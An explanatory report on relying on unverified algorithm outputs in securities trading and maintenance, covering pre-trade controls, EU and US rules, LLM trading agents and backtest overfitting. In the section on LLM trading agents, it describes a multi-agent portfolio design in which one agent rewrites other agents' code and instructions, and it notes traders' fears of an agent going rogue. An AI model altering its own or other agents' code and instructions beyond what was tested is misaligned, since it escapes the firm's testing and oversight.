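# Automated Algorithms in Securities Trading, Maintenance Scheduling and Other Critical Decisions, and Reliance on Unverified Outputs

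## What does it mean to rely on an algorithm's output without checking it?

Automated decision systems are computer programs that make, or help make, decisions that people used to make on their own. In securities markets, they choose when and where to send orders. In factories, railways and airlines, they estimate which parts will soon fail and schedule the repairs. Courts, hospitals and armed forces use related systems to rank risks. The people responsible for the results often act on these systems' outputs without checking them first. Sometimes there is no time to check, nobody at the organisation understands the method, or the correct answer becomes known only months later, if ever.

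### Two decisions

Suppose a pension fund wants to sell 200,000 shares in one company. Selling them all at once would push the price down, so a trader at the fund's broker hands the job to an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into small ones and decides when and where to send them. The trader sets a minimum price and a deadline of market close. The program uses recent trading to estimate how many shares will change hands over the next few minutes, works out how many it can sell without moving the price, and compares several exchanges. Mid-morning, it sends one exchange an order to sell 400 shares, and another firm's program buys them within milliseconds.

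The trading desk manager could know nothing about that particular order when it went out, because the sale was over before anyone could have read it. But she could know the limits the trader had set, how the program had done on earlier orders, and whether the firm had tested this version. Later she can look up the sale price, but not what the same 400 shares would have fetched if the program had waited, since the sale itself may have moved the market.

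Maintenance runs at a slower pace. At a water company, a pump's shaft turns in a bearing, and a sensor on the housing records vibration. Each night a program reduces the recordings to a few figures, such as the strength of the vibration at frequencies typical of a damaged bearing. From these it computes a 3% chance that the bearing will fail within the next month. The company's alert threshold, the score above which the system orders work, is 5%. The mechanic's list for the week therefore includes an instruction to leave the bearing in place, and the mechanic follows it.

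The manager responsible for the pump has days to think. He could read the algorithm's score, confirm that the sensor is working, or have the pump opened. Only opening the pump would show whether the bearing is sound. He would learn little by waiting, because the bearing will probably last the month whether its true risk of failure is 3% or 6%. If a crew replaces it at the next overhaul, nobody will learn how long it would have run.

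### Terms

Both managers relied on a model, which is a quantitative method that turns input data into an estimate, such as a price forecast or a probability of failure. The output is the forecast, score, alert, order or schedule that the system delivers to the person or machine that acts on it. The pump's model produced an estimate of 3%, and a separate rule, the threshold, turned that estimate into an instruction to do nothing. If the company had set the threshold carelessly, the instruction could be wrong even though the estimate was right.

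Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification means checking that a system does what its specification says, for example that the program reads the right sensor, uses the right units and compares the score with 5%, not 50%. Validation means checking that a model is sound and accurate enough for how it is used, for example that vibration in this type of bearing signals failure early enough to plan a repair. A program can pass every verification test and still use a worthless method. Banks and their supervisors use the term "model risk" for the possibility of loss from a wrong model or from misusing a sound one. US regulators have published guidance on model risk since 2011, and the current version is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

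An unverified output is one that somebody acts on before anyone has checked it independently of the system that produced it. The term describes a single output at the moment of use, so an order for 400 shares can reach the exchange unverified even if the broker spent months testing its execution algorithm. An unverified output isn't necessarily wrong. Most of those from a good system are correct, but it is hard for a manager to tell whether the system is good.

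### Degrees of automation

How much an unverified output matters depends partly on whether a person can step in before it leads to action. Some systems give a forecast or a score to a person, who decides what to do. Others act unless a person monitoring them steps in with an override, a human decision that replaces or changes the algorithm's. Still others act alone, because nobody can step in before the action takes effect. One example is a pre-trade control, an automatic limit that can block an order before it reaches the market.

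The same system can fall under different headings depending on the time scale. The trader can cancel what remains of the 200,000 shares at any point in the day, so for the whole order the execution algorithm acts unless stopped, but for the 400 shares it acted alone.

When the pump's score is below the threshold, no one has a reason to look at the pump. The absence of an alert then determines what happens about as much as an order would, even though the system officially only advises. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output, or the lack of one, in place of other evidence, makes this more likely. A company therefore cannot show that a person makes the decisions just by describing its system as advisory.

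### Three grounds for reliance

A manager who acts on an unverified output can still have good reasons for doing so. Those reasons come from understanding the method, from independent tests of it, or from its track record in cases where the outcome is known.

Someone who understands a method can predict when it will fail. An engineer who knows that a pump's model relies on vibration at certain frequencies also knows that a loose sensor will give it bad data, and that it will miss faults that cause no vibration. People have this understanding before the output arrives, so they keep it even when the algorithm is fast, although nobody has time to apply it to each of thousands of trading orders. Opacity limits this understanding more than speed does. A model may combine so many variables that no one can trace how it reached a figure, or a supplier may keep the method secret.

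Explainability methods offer a partial remedy. Feature importance ranks the input variables by their overall influence on a model's predictions. Shapley values divide a single prediction among the variables, according to what each contributes across all combinations of the others. But many explainability methods estimate an opaque model's behaviour from outside, and the estimate may be wrong in the unusual case that worries the manager. Understanding also suffers when outcomes arrive late, because an engineer with a wrong theory of why bearings fail may go on believing it if there are no failures to compare it with.

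A manager needs to understand less about an algorithm's method to test its output independently. A mechanic can open the pump, or a laboratory can look for metal particles in its oil. A trading firm can compare a price with one from a separate data supplier. A second model trained on the same faulty records is not an independent test, because it will tend to repeat the first one's errors. When outputs come too fast for people to test each one, the firm can only set automatic limits beforehand and check samples afterwards. If the firm can't see how the algorithm works, it is hard to choose which cases are worth testing. A forecast may also have nothing to be tested against yet. For example, a mechanic who finds a bearing intact today has only indirect evidence about its condition next month.

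The remaining justification is a track record, which can support relying on a method that nobody understands. Speed can even help, because an execution algorithm that trades all day records thousands of prices. But a record supports a new output only if the new conditions resemble the old ones, and it is hard to tell which similarities matter when the model is opaque. Missing outcomes are a bigger problem. Suppose the water company has 40 bearings, each with an estimated 3% chance of failing this month. If the estimates are right, it should expect 1.2 failures. If the true risk is 6%, it should expect 2.4, but if the bearings fail independently, there is still about a 30% chance that it will see one failure or none. A month with few failures is therefore weak evidence that the model is accurate, and replacing bearings early removes some of the evidence the company would otherwise have had.

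It can still be right to act without checking. Suppose inspecting one bearing costs £2,500 in lost production, an unexpected failure costs £50,000, and an inspection always catches a failing bearing in time for a cheap repair. At a 3% risk of failure, an inspection saves an expected £1,500 (0.03 × £50,000), which is less than it costs. A manager who distrusts the model and opens all 40 pumps spends £100,000 to avoid an expected loss of £60,000. If the true risk is 6%, the expected loss is £120,000 and the inspections are worth the money. The break-even point is 5%, which is where the company set its threshold. Skipping the inspections is therefore right if the risk is about 3% but a mistake if it is twice as high. One month of failures cannot show which is true, so the soundness of the manager's decision depends on the other evidence for the 3% estimate.

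### How common the situation is in finance

Nobody publishes a count of unverified outputs, but regulators and researchers have asked financial firms how well they understand the artificial intelligence (AI) they use and how much they let it decide.

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports on a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator, which 118 firms answered. Among those that used AI or planned to, 46% reported only a "partial understanding" of the AI technologies in their operations, and 34% a "complete understanding". Firms attributed the gap largely to models they had bought from others. Automated decision-making played some part in 55% of AI uses. Of these, 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning the system could make a range of decisions alone but left critical or ambiguous ones to human oversight. Only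 2% of all uses were fully autonomous.

Those figures also show that using an explainability method does not guarantee complete understanding. Of the firms using AI in 2024, 81% applied at least one such method, but only about a third claimed to understand their AI completely. 88% monitored accuracy or similar measures of performance, which suggests that many relied on the AI's track record where they did not fully understand how it worked.

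The regulators published the results of their next survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 86% of them used AI, against 75% in 2024, though the regulators cautioned that the two samples differ. The 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire also answered questions about AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Four in five had deployed them. The firms' answers, which overlap because one firm can use several kinds of agent, show how far they let the agents go:

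| What the agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with some autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement | 2% |

No more than 9% expected to use agents for sensitive steps such as executing trades or initiating payments, even counting plans for the coming year. Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, also described autonomous trading by AI as limited. This finding about AI agents does not mean that people approve most trades, because an execution algorithm like the pension fund's can follow fixed rules without an AI agent.

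Wraight reported in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) that 77% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of the AI systems they had built themselves, while 24% claimed it of systems from outside suppliers. The 2024 question had not separated the two. For outside systems, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and on contracts. A contract can settle who pays for an error, but it gives the firm no evidence about whether an output is right. An assurance is only as reliable as the supplier's own testing, which the customer may be unable to see. Limited transparency was a major constraint on using outside systems for 34% of respondents. Mistakes would do the most harm in systems that firms rate as highly material to their business, and outside systems made up 53% of these, up from 35% in 2024.

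According to DIGIT, 94% of firms had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and about as many reported periodic reviews of their systems.

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, found a similar pattern in a worldwide survey of 628 organisations, conducted between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 352 were financial firms and the rest were AI suppliers and regulators. Among the financial firms, 81% were adopting AI and 52% were at least piloting agents. Half used explainability methods, and the rest did not or were unsure. The British figure for 2024 was 81%, but the difference does not indicate a decline, because the Cambridge sample includes many small firms and covers 151 jurisdictions. Of the suppliers, 52% rated their customers' skill with explainability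 methods as low or non-existent.

In the Cambridge survey, 56% of regulators listed opacity among the main risks, compared with 37% of firms. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance suggests that firms may care less about tracing a model's logic if they are confident that its outputs are accurate. Relying on a model's track record in this way is reasonable when the firm learns whether the outputs were right. Firms were more concerned than regulators about losing human oversight, which 55% of firms and 42% of regulators named as a risk. The centre says this is a concern because errors become harder to detect, and may spread faster, as more decisions become automatic. The survey recorded opinions rather than actual errors. Respondents volunteered and assessed their own organisations, and firms with a keen interest in AI were probably more likely to reply.

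## How do algorithms trade securities, and where do people still intervene?

Trading programs do several jobs. An execution algorithm carries out a purchase or sale that a person or another program has decided on. A market-making algorithm continuously offers to buy a security at one price and to sell it at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference. An investment algorithm chooses what to buy or sell. One trade can involve all three, as when a fund's investment algorithm picks a share to sell, a broker's execution algorithm sells it, and a market maker's algorithm buys it.

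People have the least time to intervene in market making. Suppose a program offers to buy a share at €3.999 and sell it at €4.001. It earns €0.002 each time it buys and sells a share. If bad news moves the price to €3.95 before the program withdraws its offer to buy, it loses €0.049 on each share it buys, about as much as it earns from buying and selling 25 shares. Nobody could approve each price in time, so people set limits beforehand, such as the largest number of shares the program may hold.

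### How much trading is algorithmic?

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, defines algorithmic trading broadly. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) classes trading as algorithmic if a program decides any feature of an order other than the choice of exchange, such as its timing, price or quantity, even if a trader approves every order before it goes out. A trade does not count if a program only identifies an opportunity and a person then places the order by hand. ESMA considers professional trading without algorithms "an exception nowadays", though it gives no percentage.

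*AI and the stock market* (London School of Economics, 2025) repeats a common estimate that algorithms make 60% to 70% of trades, but does not name a market or give a definition. Better-sourced figures come from India's National Stock Exchange (NSE), the world's third-largest share exchange by number of trades, according to its own *Market Pulse July 2026*. Algorithms accounted for about 54% of the value of trades in NSE's cash market for shares by the end of February 2025, according to exchange data reported in Business Standard's *Trading with machine*.

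A more recent measure covers only the servers that trading firms place inside the exchange's data centre to save time. These servers accounted for a record 43.4% of cash-market turnover, according to TradingQnA's *NSE Market Pulse June 2026* (2026). This leaves out execution algorithms that run elsewhere, so the full algorithmic share is probably higher.

Mampatta reported in *On the way out?* that dealer-led systems handled more than 60% of NSE's cash turnover in the 2015 financial year and about 25.1% in 2026. This decline does not show how much algorithmic trading has grown, because some investors who used to telephone a dealer now place their own orders through an app.

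Firms also vary in how much they use algorithms. The TRADE's *Beyond the Data* reports that about 33% of respondents to a survey of hedge funds used algorithms for more than 80% of their trading by value in 2025, up from 29% a year earlier.

### From data to an order

Suppose an asset manager in Paris holds 2.5 million shares in a company, worth €4 each, and uses a model to choose its investments. Overnight, its programs collect prices, company accounts and news, and check them for gaps or implausible values. Data staff see a list of warnings in the morning and have an hour or two to deal with them before the market opens. They can miss an error that looks plausible. If the company splits each share into two, for example, the price halves, and a program with no record of the split will treat this as a 50% loss.

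The model forecasts that the shares will return 1% less than the market over the next month. Analysts can read the forecast and the data behind it, but they won't know the outcome for a month. Even then, they will learn little from one result, because a share's price often moves by much more than 1% in a month for unrelated reasons.

Another program turns the forecasts for several hundred companies into a list of trades, taking into account trading costs and limits such as the largest stake the fund may hold in one company. For this company, it proposes selling 1,000,000 shares. A portfolio manager has perhaps half an hour to review the list, which is enough to question a few surprising trades but not to rework them all. At a more automated firm, the list may go straight to a broker without anyone first considering whether the sale is a good idea.

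### Selling a million shares

The asset manager instructs its broker to sell the shares at 10% of market volume. The broker's execution algorithm tracks how many shares are trading and adjusts its sales to stay at 10% of the total. It splits the order into small orders and sends them to exchanges. Traders call the whole order the parent order and the small ones child orders.

If other investors trade 22,500 shares a minute, the program sells 2,500, which brings the total to 25,000. At that rate, selling a million shares takes 400 minutes. If the program starts at 9:00, it will finish at 15:40.

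By noon, the program has sold 450,000 shares. Then market volume triples. Other investors now trade 67,500 shares a minute, so the program raises its own sales to 7,500 a minute to stay at 10% of total volume. At that rate, it will sell the remaining 550,000 shares in 73 minutes instead of 220, and finish at about 13:13.

Selling faster makes sense if a large buyer has arrived, but the program does not check why volume rose. If other shareholders are selling because of bad news, the program sells three times as fast into a falling market. Volume can also rise because fast traders are passing the same shares back and forth, and there may then be no more long-term buyers than before.

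Other execution algorithms would react differently. A time-weighted program sells equal amounts in each period, so it would continue at 2,500 shares a minute and its share of volume would fall to about 3.6%. A volume-weighted program in its simplest form follows the stock's usual trading pattern over the day, so an unexpected surge would not change its schedule. Both would avoid selling quickly into a panic but would also take less advantage of a large buyer.

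The broker's trader can prepare for a surge by setting a minimum price or a maximum number of shares per minute. Otherwise, she has to notice the surge while watching many other orders. If that takes her five minutes, the program sells 37,500 shares in that time, compared with 12,500 at the earlier rate. She can then slow the program, pause it or cancel the rest of the parent order. As in the pension fund's sale, the program sends child orders too fast for her to review each one.

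### Blocks, throttles and kill switches

A child order passes through the broker's pre-trade controls before it reaches the exchange. These checks take far less than a second, and nobody sees them unless one stops an order or raises a warning. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016), known as RTS 6, requires them to include limits on an order's price, value and size, and on how many messages a firm sends to the exchange.

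A hard block stops any order that exceeds a fixed limit. ESMA does not consider a block hard if the trader or the trading desk can override it, and it says traders should not be able to avoid the block by splitting the order. RTS 6 lets a firm submit a blocked order in exceptional cases, but the risk management function must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it.

A soft block has a lower limit and only warns the trader, who can override the warning. ESMA recommends that overriding it take some effort, such as entering the order's details again, because people may otherwise dismiss warnings out of habit. In 2022, a Citigroup trader overrode warnings before sending a mistaken order that caused a brief crash in European share prices.

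Suppose the broker's soft limit for a parent order is €10 million and its hard limit is €20 million. The asset manager wants to sell 1,000,000 shares, worth €4 million. If somebody types an extra zero, the order is worth €40 million and the hard limit blocks it. If somebody types 3,000,000, the order is worth €12 million and the trader sees a warning. But the order passes both limits if somebody types 2,000,000 or enters a purchase instead of a sale, or if the model has picked the wrong company. A limit on price would stop an offer to sell at €0.40, but it would not stop a sale at today's market price that turns out next month to have been a mistake.

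Tight limits also block sound orders, especially on volatile days, when a fund may most need to trade. ESMA expects firms to record how often each control triggers and to use those figures when they revise the limits.

Checks on single orders can also miss a program that repeats the same order. A child order for 2,500 shares is worth only €10,000, but 1,000 copies of it would sell 2.5 million shares. ESMA therefore expects firms to limit the parent order, each child order and the running total of child orders. RTS 6 also requires a throttle that disables the system after a strategy has run a set number of times, until a designated employee restarts it. Knight Capital, a US trading firm, had no effective control of this kind when its software sent millions of unintended orders in 2012.

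Firms need a kill switch for faults that no limit catches. The switch immediately cancels orders that are waiting at exchanges. ESMA has specified that a single decision should be enough to withdraw all of a firm's orders or any subset of them. The person using the switch does not need to know what has gone wrong. But the firm must also stop the program, which may otherwise send new orders. The switch also cannot reverse completed trades. If the broker stopped everything at 12:05 in the example, 487,500 shares would already have been sold. The asset manager would still own the other 512,500 and would have to decide what to do with them.

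Once an order passes the broker's controls, the exchange matches it with a buyer's order. Exchanges have their own limits, but ESMA says firms should not rely solely on them.

RTS 6 requires the firm to monitor its trading in real time and generate alerts within five seconds of an event. In that time, the execution algorithm in the example sells about 625 shares, and a market-making program that sends 1,000 orders a second sends 5,000. The trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk function both have to watch for problems. ESMA doesn't consider the head of the trader's own desk independent, and it doesn't think an IT department has the authority to challenge a trader.

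Slower checks follow. The firm compares its records with the exchange's, and a surveillance program looks for signs of market manipulation and must issue any alerts by the next trading day. The asset manager can also compare its sale price with the day's average. None of these checks can show whether the model was right to sell.

### Rules in the United States and the European Union

The main US rule on these controls is Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, adopted in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). It applies to brokers that can trade directly on an exchange or a similar trading system, including those that let customers trade through their connection. The rule covers orders from both people and algorithms.

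*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires a broker's controls to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. The controls must also be reasonably designed to reject orders that have an inappropriate price or size or that look like duplicates. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these financial limits, so customers cannot loosen them. It must also review the controls at least once a year. Its chief executive, who will never see most of the orders, must certify each year that the controls comply and is therefore answerable for the system.

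Under RTS 6, a firm must test a new algorithm separately from its live systems and check that it works properly with the exchange's systems. Before using it, the firm must limit the number of securities it can trade, the size and number of its orders, and the number of exchanges it can use. Every year, the firm must test whether its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades of the previous six months.

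Much of this is verification, as this report uses the term. The tests should show that an algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly markets, but they do not have to show that its forecasts are accurate. To assess accuracy, firms rely largely on backtests, which simulate how a strategy would have performed on past data. RTS 6 also exempts an investment algorithm from its testing requirements if people carry out all of its orders by hand. This may prevent a runaway series of orders, but it does not improve the algorithm's forecasts.

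ESMA published its briefing in February 2026 because national regulators were applying the rules differently. The briefing is not binding, but it explains what regulators should expect from firms. Firms must retest an algorithm after a material change, which ESMA defines as any modification that may alter the algorithm's behaviour, risks or compliance with the rules. Examples include using it for a new type of security, replacing a data supplier and retraining a machine learning model.

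ESMA also warns that small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. For example, if a firm raises the size of an algorithm's orders by 1% every week, the orders will be about 68% larger after a year.

A firm that buys an algorithm from a supplier remains fully responsible for complying with the rules. ESMA expects the firm to have access to test records and be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. The firm may use a contract to cover technical requirements it cannot meet itself, but it should help set the pre-trade limits. By this standard, the supplier assurances and contracts that most British firms reported relying on for outside AI systems would not be enough by themselves. ESMA's briefing does not apply to UK firms, but the law firm CMS suggests in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* that they may find it useful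 because UK rules are similar.

### LLM trading agents

An LLM trading agent uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, to read market information and choose or place trades. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 185 studies and described how these agents usually work. The agent takes in prices, news and sometimes charts, and retrieves records of earlier decisions and their results from a memory. The language model then reasons about what to do, often in several written steps, and another part of the system turns its decision into orders. The results go back into the memory and can influence the next decision.

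The execution algorithm in the example followed a fixed rule when volume surged, so an engineer could have calculated its response in advance. An LLM agent could read the news, conclude that the company had issued a profit warning, and pause the sale or speed it up. It could also act on a false report. Its answer may differ from one run to the next, so passing a test once is weaker evidence than it would be for a fixed program.

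Unlike older forecasting models, agents can also write out reasons for their decisions. But a convincing explanation may not describe what led to the trade. Xia and colleagues note that firms need structured records of what the agent saw and did if its explanations are to match its actions.

*The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) describes a more ambitious design, in which 44 agents decide how to divide an institution's money among 18 types of investment. One agent assesses the economy, and others estimate the return and risk of each type of investment. Another 21 agents each propose a portfolio using a different method, then criticise and vote on each other's proposals. A final agent combines the best ones and writes a memo for the board. The agents take minutes to do work that takes a team days or weeks. People write the investment policy that sets the goals and limits,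 and oversee the process.

Ang and colleagues, who all help run the company Altbridge, regard this as a promotion for the human staff, who move from doing the analysis to designing and supervising it. They leave open whether the resulting decisions are better. They acknowledge that nobody can fully backtest such a system, because language models' training data already includes information about past markets.

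The CFA Institute, the investment profession's main qualifying body, published a more cautious article, also titled *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (2026). The article lists risks including errors that spread from agent to agent, groupthink and weak auditability, and warns that AI is least reliable when markets are under the most stress. Ang and colleagues, by contrast, count the agents' written justifications as an advantage for auditors. The justifications give a reviewer more to read than a bare forecast, but 44 agents can produce more text than a committee has time to check. Agreement among the agents is also weak evidence if they share the same underlying model.

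In their design, an agent also compares past forecasts with actual returns and rewrites the other agents' code and instructions. If such a system traded on an EU exchange, a rewrite that altered how it chose orders would be a material change and require new tests. The firm would have to test each of these rewrites before using it, and the delay would remove some of the benefit of a system that improves itself.

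RTS 6 does not mention AI, but ESMA expects firms to cover it in their annual assessments and to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. CMS points out that many AI tools may not be explainable in this way. The EU's AI Act does not currently class AI trading systems as high-risk, so its strictest obligations do not apply to them.

### Adoption by late 2026

Most of this research concerns experimental systems. Of the studies that Xia and colleagues reviewed, 80 tested an agent's trades in a simulation, on past data or in a live market, and only 47 of those reported how they treated transaction costs. Firms have been slower to give agents control. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reported that nearly half of the capital markets firms in a survey had generative AI in production, but that its autonomy remained limited.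 Similarly, few firms in the Bank of England survey expected to let agents execute trades.

Some firms use agents before any trade takes place. The hedge fund company Man Group confirmed in mid-2025 that it had deployed AlphaGPT, a system that comes up with trading ideas, writes the code for them and backtests them, according to the CFA Institute. Others use AI for execution while people supervise, an approach that a senior investment executive at the asset manager Acadian discussed in Lyudvig's *AI Expands Scope of Buy-Side Trading* (2026). Agent features are also becoming common in the software that traders use for everyday work, as Graham (2026) noted in *Agents are invading. Will it stick?*

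Figures on the adoption of AI agents are hard to compare because firms define "agent" differently. *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) advises scepticism about banks' claims for this reason. Counting agents also misses other uses of AI. ESMA reports that some firms use neural networks and generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional algorithms then turn into orders, often with no human intervention. Such a firm can truthfully report having no autonomous agents even though AI signals determine some of its trades.

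Traders think fully agentic trading is far off, St. Clair (2026) reported in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*. They cited the risk of an agent going rogue and the value of relationships between people. Traders have an obvious interest in this conclusion, and some of their managers are considering more automation. In *AI could shrink trader roles*, executives at DekaBank and BNP Paribas's asset management arm named hedging and bond trading among the areas suited to it. One option under discussion was to replace ten traders with eight agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager.

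Automation can leave fewer people to supervise it, even without agents. Karim Awenat, a head of trading at the asset manager Invesco, argued in The TRADE's *Automation cannot replace human traders, experts stress* that investment firms had used automation to have fewer traders handle more volume, leaving desks under-resourced. A trader on such a desk has less time to notice that an algorithm has tripled its rate of selling, or to consider a warning before clicking through it.

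## Why can a profitable backtest fail to show that a trading model works?

Pre-trade controls can stop an order that is too large, but they cannot show whether the model behind it chooses investments well. A manager's main evidence for approving a new strategy is usually a backtest on past data. A backtest may be profitable because the strategy works, because a researcher tried many strategies and kept the luckiest one, or because the model already had information about what happened next.

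### What the manager sees

Suppose a researcher at an asset manager proposes a strategy for trading European shares. The proposal includes a chart of the profits the strategy would have made over the past five years and its Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. The strategy would have earned an average of 8% a year above the risk-free rate, with a standard deviation of 8%, so its Sharpe ratio is 1. For comparison, Gençay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, calculated a ratio of 0.85 for a fund that tracked the S&P 500 index of US shares from 2017 to 2025.

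Five years of returns give only an estimate of a strategy's true annual Sharpe ratio, with a standard error of roughly 0.45 (1 divided by the square root of the number of years). A worthless strategy, with a true ratio of zero, would therefore show a ratio of 1 or more in about one five-year backtest in 80. A ratio that high is fairly strong evidence that the strategy works if the researcher tested no others. But researchers do not normally state in the proposal for a strategy how many others they tested.

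### The best of many worthless strategies

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, worked out how much a search inflates the result. If a researcher backtests N independent strategies over y years and all of them are worthless, the best one has an expected annual Sharpe ratio of approximately:

[(1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))] ÷ √y

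Here γ is about 0.577 (the Euler–Mascheroni constant), e is about 2.718, and Z⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. The part in square brackets depends only on the number of trials and gives the luckiest strategy's expected result in standard errors above zero. Dividing by √y converts this into a Sharpe ratio.

For 45 strategies, Z⁻¹(1 − 1/45) is 2.01 and Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(45e)) is 2.40, so the bracket is 0.423 × 2.01 + 0.577 × 2.40, or about 2.24. With five years of data, the expected best Sharpe ratio among 45 worthless strategies is 2.24 ÷ √5, or 1.00, which matches the Sharpe ratio of the proposal on the manager's desk.

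The same formula gives the length of backtest needed to keep the expected best ratio down to 1:

| Worthless strategies tried | Expected best Sharpe ratio over five years | Years of data that keep it at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 1.13 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 10.6 |

When a researcher tries 45 independent strategies on five years of data, the best one has about a 44% chance of reaching a Sharpe ratio of 1, far above the one chance in 80 for a single strategy. Bailey and colleagues overstate the risk when they write that a researcher who tries more than 45 is "almost guaranteed" to find a strategy with that ratio. The best strategy's expected ratio is 1, but that is an average over many searches, and a single search can fall short of it.

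They also generated about four years of daily prices at random, so that there was no real pattern to find, and searched for the best monthly trading rule. They varied the day of entry, the holding period, the loss at which to exit, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best of 8,800 combinations had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard test that did not account for the search gave a less than 1% probability that the rule's true Sharpe ratio was below zero.

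Researchers often guard against this by holding back some of the data and testing the finished strategy on it. The result is good evidence if they use the held-out data only once. If they test 45 strategies on it and propose the winner, they have used the held-out data to choose the strategy, and the manager can't tell this from the chart.

A backtest can mislead without anyone being dishonest. Bailey and colleagues think most researchers and fund managers believe in their backtests. They also suspect that successful strategies often combine a real insight with some overfitting, which means fitting a model to chance patterns in past data. Such a strategy may still be worth using, but a manager who believes its inflated Sharpe ratio will probably put too much money into it.

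### The deflated Sharpe ratio

*The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) proposes a correction for searching through many strategies and for returns that are not normally distributed. Despite its name, the deflated Sharpe ratio is a probability.

Gençay applied it to a search by an agent built on the language model GPT-4.1. The agent proposed 100 strategies for trading shares in large US companies, and the system recorded all 102 backtests. The best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 for 2017 to 2021, compared with 1.15 for holding equal amounts of the shares.

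The calculation starts with a threshold, SR₀, which is the Sharpe ratio that luck alone would produce. It equals the bracket from the earlier formula multiplied by the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all trials, because the luckiest trial will be further from the average when results vary more. For this search, the threshold was 1.21.

The next step compares the winner's lead over the threshold with the uncertainty in its own ratio:

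deflated Sharpe ratio = Z[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) ÷ √(1 − s × SR + (k − 1)/4 × SR²)]

Z is the standard normal distribution function, T is the number of returns, and both Sharpe ratios are per period (daily for daily returns). The skewness, s, is negative when large losses are more common than large gains. The kurtosis, k, is high when extreme returns are common. If a strategy earns a little on most days and occasionally loses a lot, its Sharpe ratio is less certain than its smooth chart suggests, so the formula gives it a lower score.

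The adjustments for skewness and kurtosis matter little in Gençay's case. The winning strategy's Sharpe ratio of 1.69 exceeded the threshold of 1.21 by 0.48, or 0.48 × √5 = 1.07 standard errors. A standard normal variable falls below 1.07 about 86% of the time, so the deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.86. This means that a strategy whose true ratio was only 1.21 would have done worse than 1.69 in 86% of such backtests, not that the winning strategy had an 86% chance of making money.

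Gençay required 0.95 and rejected the strategy. From 2022 to 2025, a period not included in the agent's search, the strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.18, compared with 0.60 for holding the shares. The rejection looks right in hindsight, although four years is too short to be sure. The 95% confidence interval for the strategy's ratio over those years ran from −0.80 to 1.14.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

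Another method measures how well the best strategy on one part of the data does on the rest. Gençay's version divides the backtest into 16 blocks of time, picks the strategy with the best Sharpe ratio in eight of them, and ranks it against all the others in the remaining eight. It repeats this for all 12,870 ways of choosing eight blocks out of 16. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of these splits in which the chosen strategy ranks in the bottom half.

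In a search over 39 funds that hold shares, bonds, commodities and currencies, Gençay found a probability of 0.80. The agent's best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.37 from 2007 to 2016, but −0.23 from 2017 to 2025.

But the strategy with the ratio of 1.69 had a probability of overfitting of only 0.01, and it also did badly later. Most of the other candidates in that search lost money, so it could keep outperforming them without earning much. A low probability of overfitting shows that the selected strategy tends to stay ahead of the other candidates, which is only weak evidence of profit if those candidates are poor.

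### Counting the trials

*QuantCortex* (2026) lists six inputs to the deflated Sharpe ratio. Anyone can calculate four of them from the winning strategy's returns: the Sharpe ratio, length, skewness and kurtosis. The other two, the number of independent trials and the variation among their Sharpe ratios, require a record of the whole search. The probability of backtest overfitting requires even more data: the returns of every strategy tried, over the same dates.

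Managers rarely have a record of how many versions of a model were tested. Bailey and colleagues observed that researchers almost never report this number, and without it nobody can assess the risk of overfitting. A firm that did not log its tests as it ran them cannot reconstruct them later.

Even a careful researcher may be unsure what to count as a candidate. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who tests four prompts with three memory settings and runs each combination five times. There are 12 candidates if the researcher picks the combination with the best average, but up to 60 if the researcher picks the best single run. Abandoned ideas and changes made after seeing the results also belong in the record.

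Counting every trial can overstate the size of the search, because similar strategies succeed and fail together. In a later paper, *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026), Gençay found that 100 recorded trials amounted to six to eight independent ones. If the 102 trials in the earlier example had been equivalent to seven independent ones, the threshold would have been about 0.66 instead of 1.21, and the deflated Sharpe ratio would have been about 0.99. The manager would then have approved the strategy that went on to earn 0.18.

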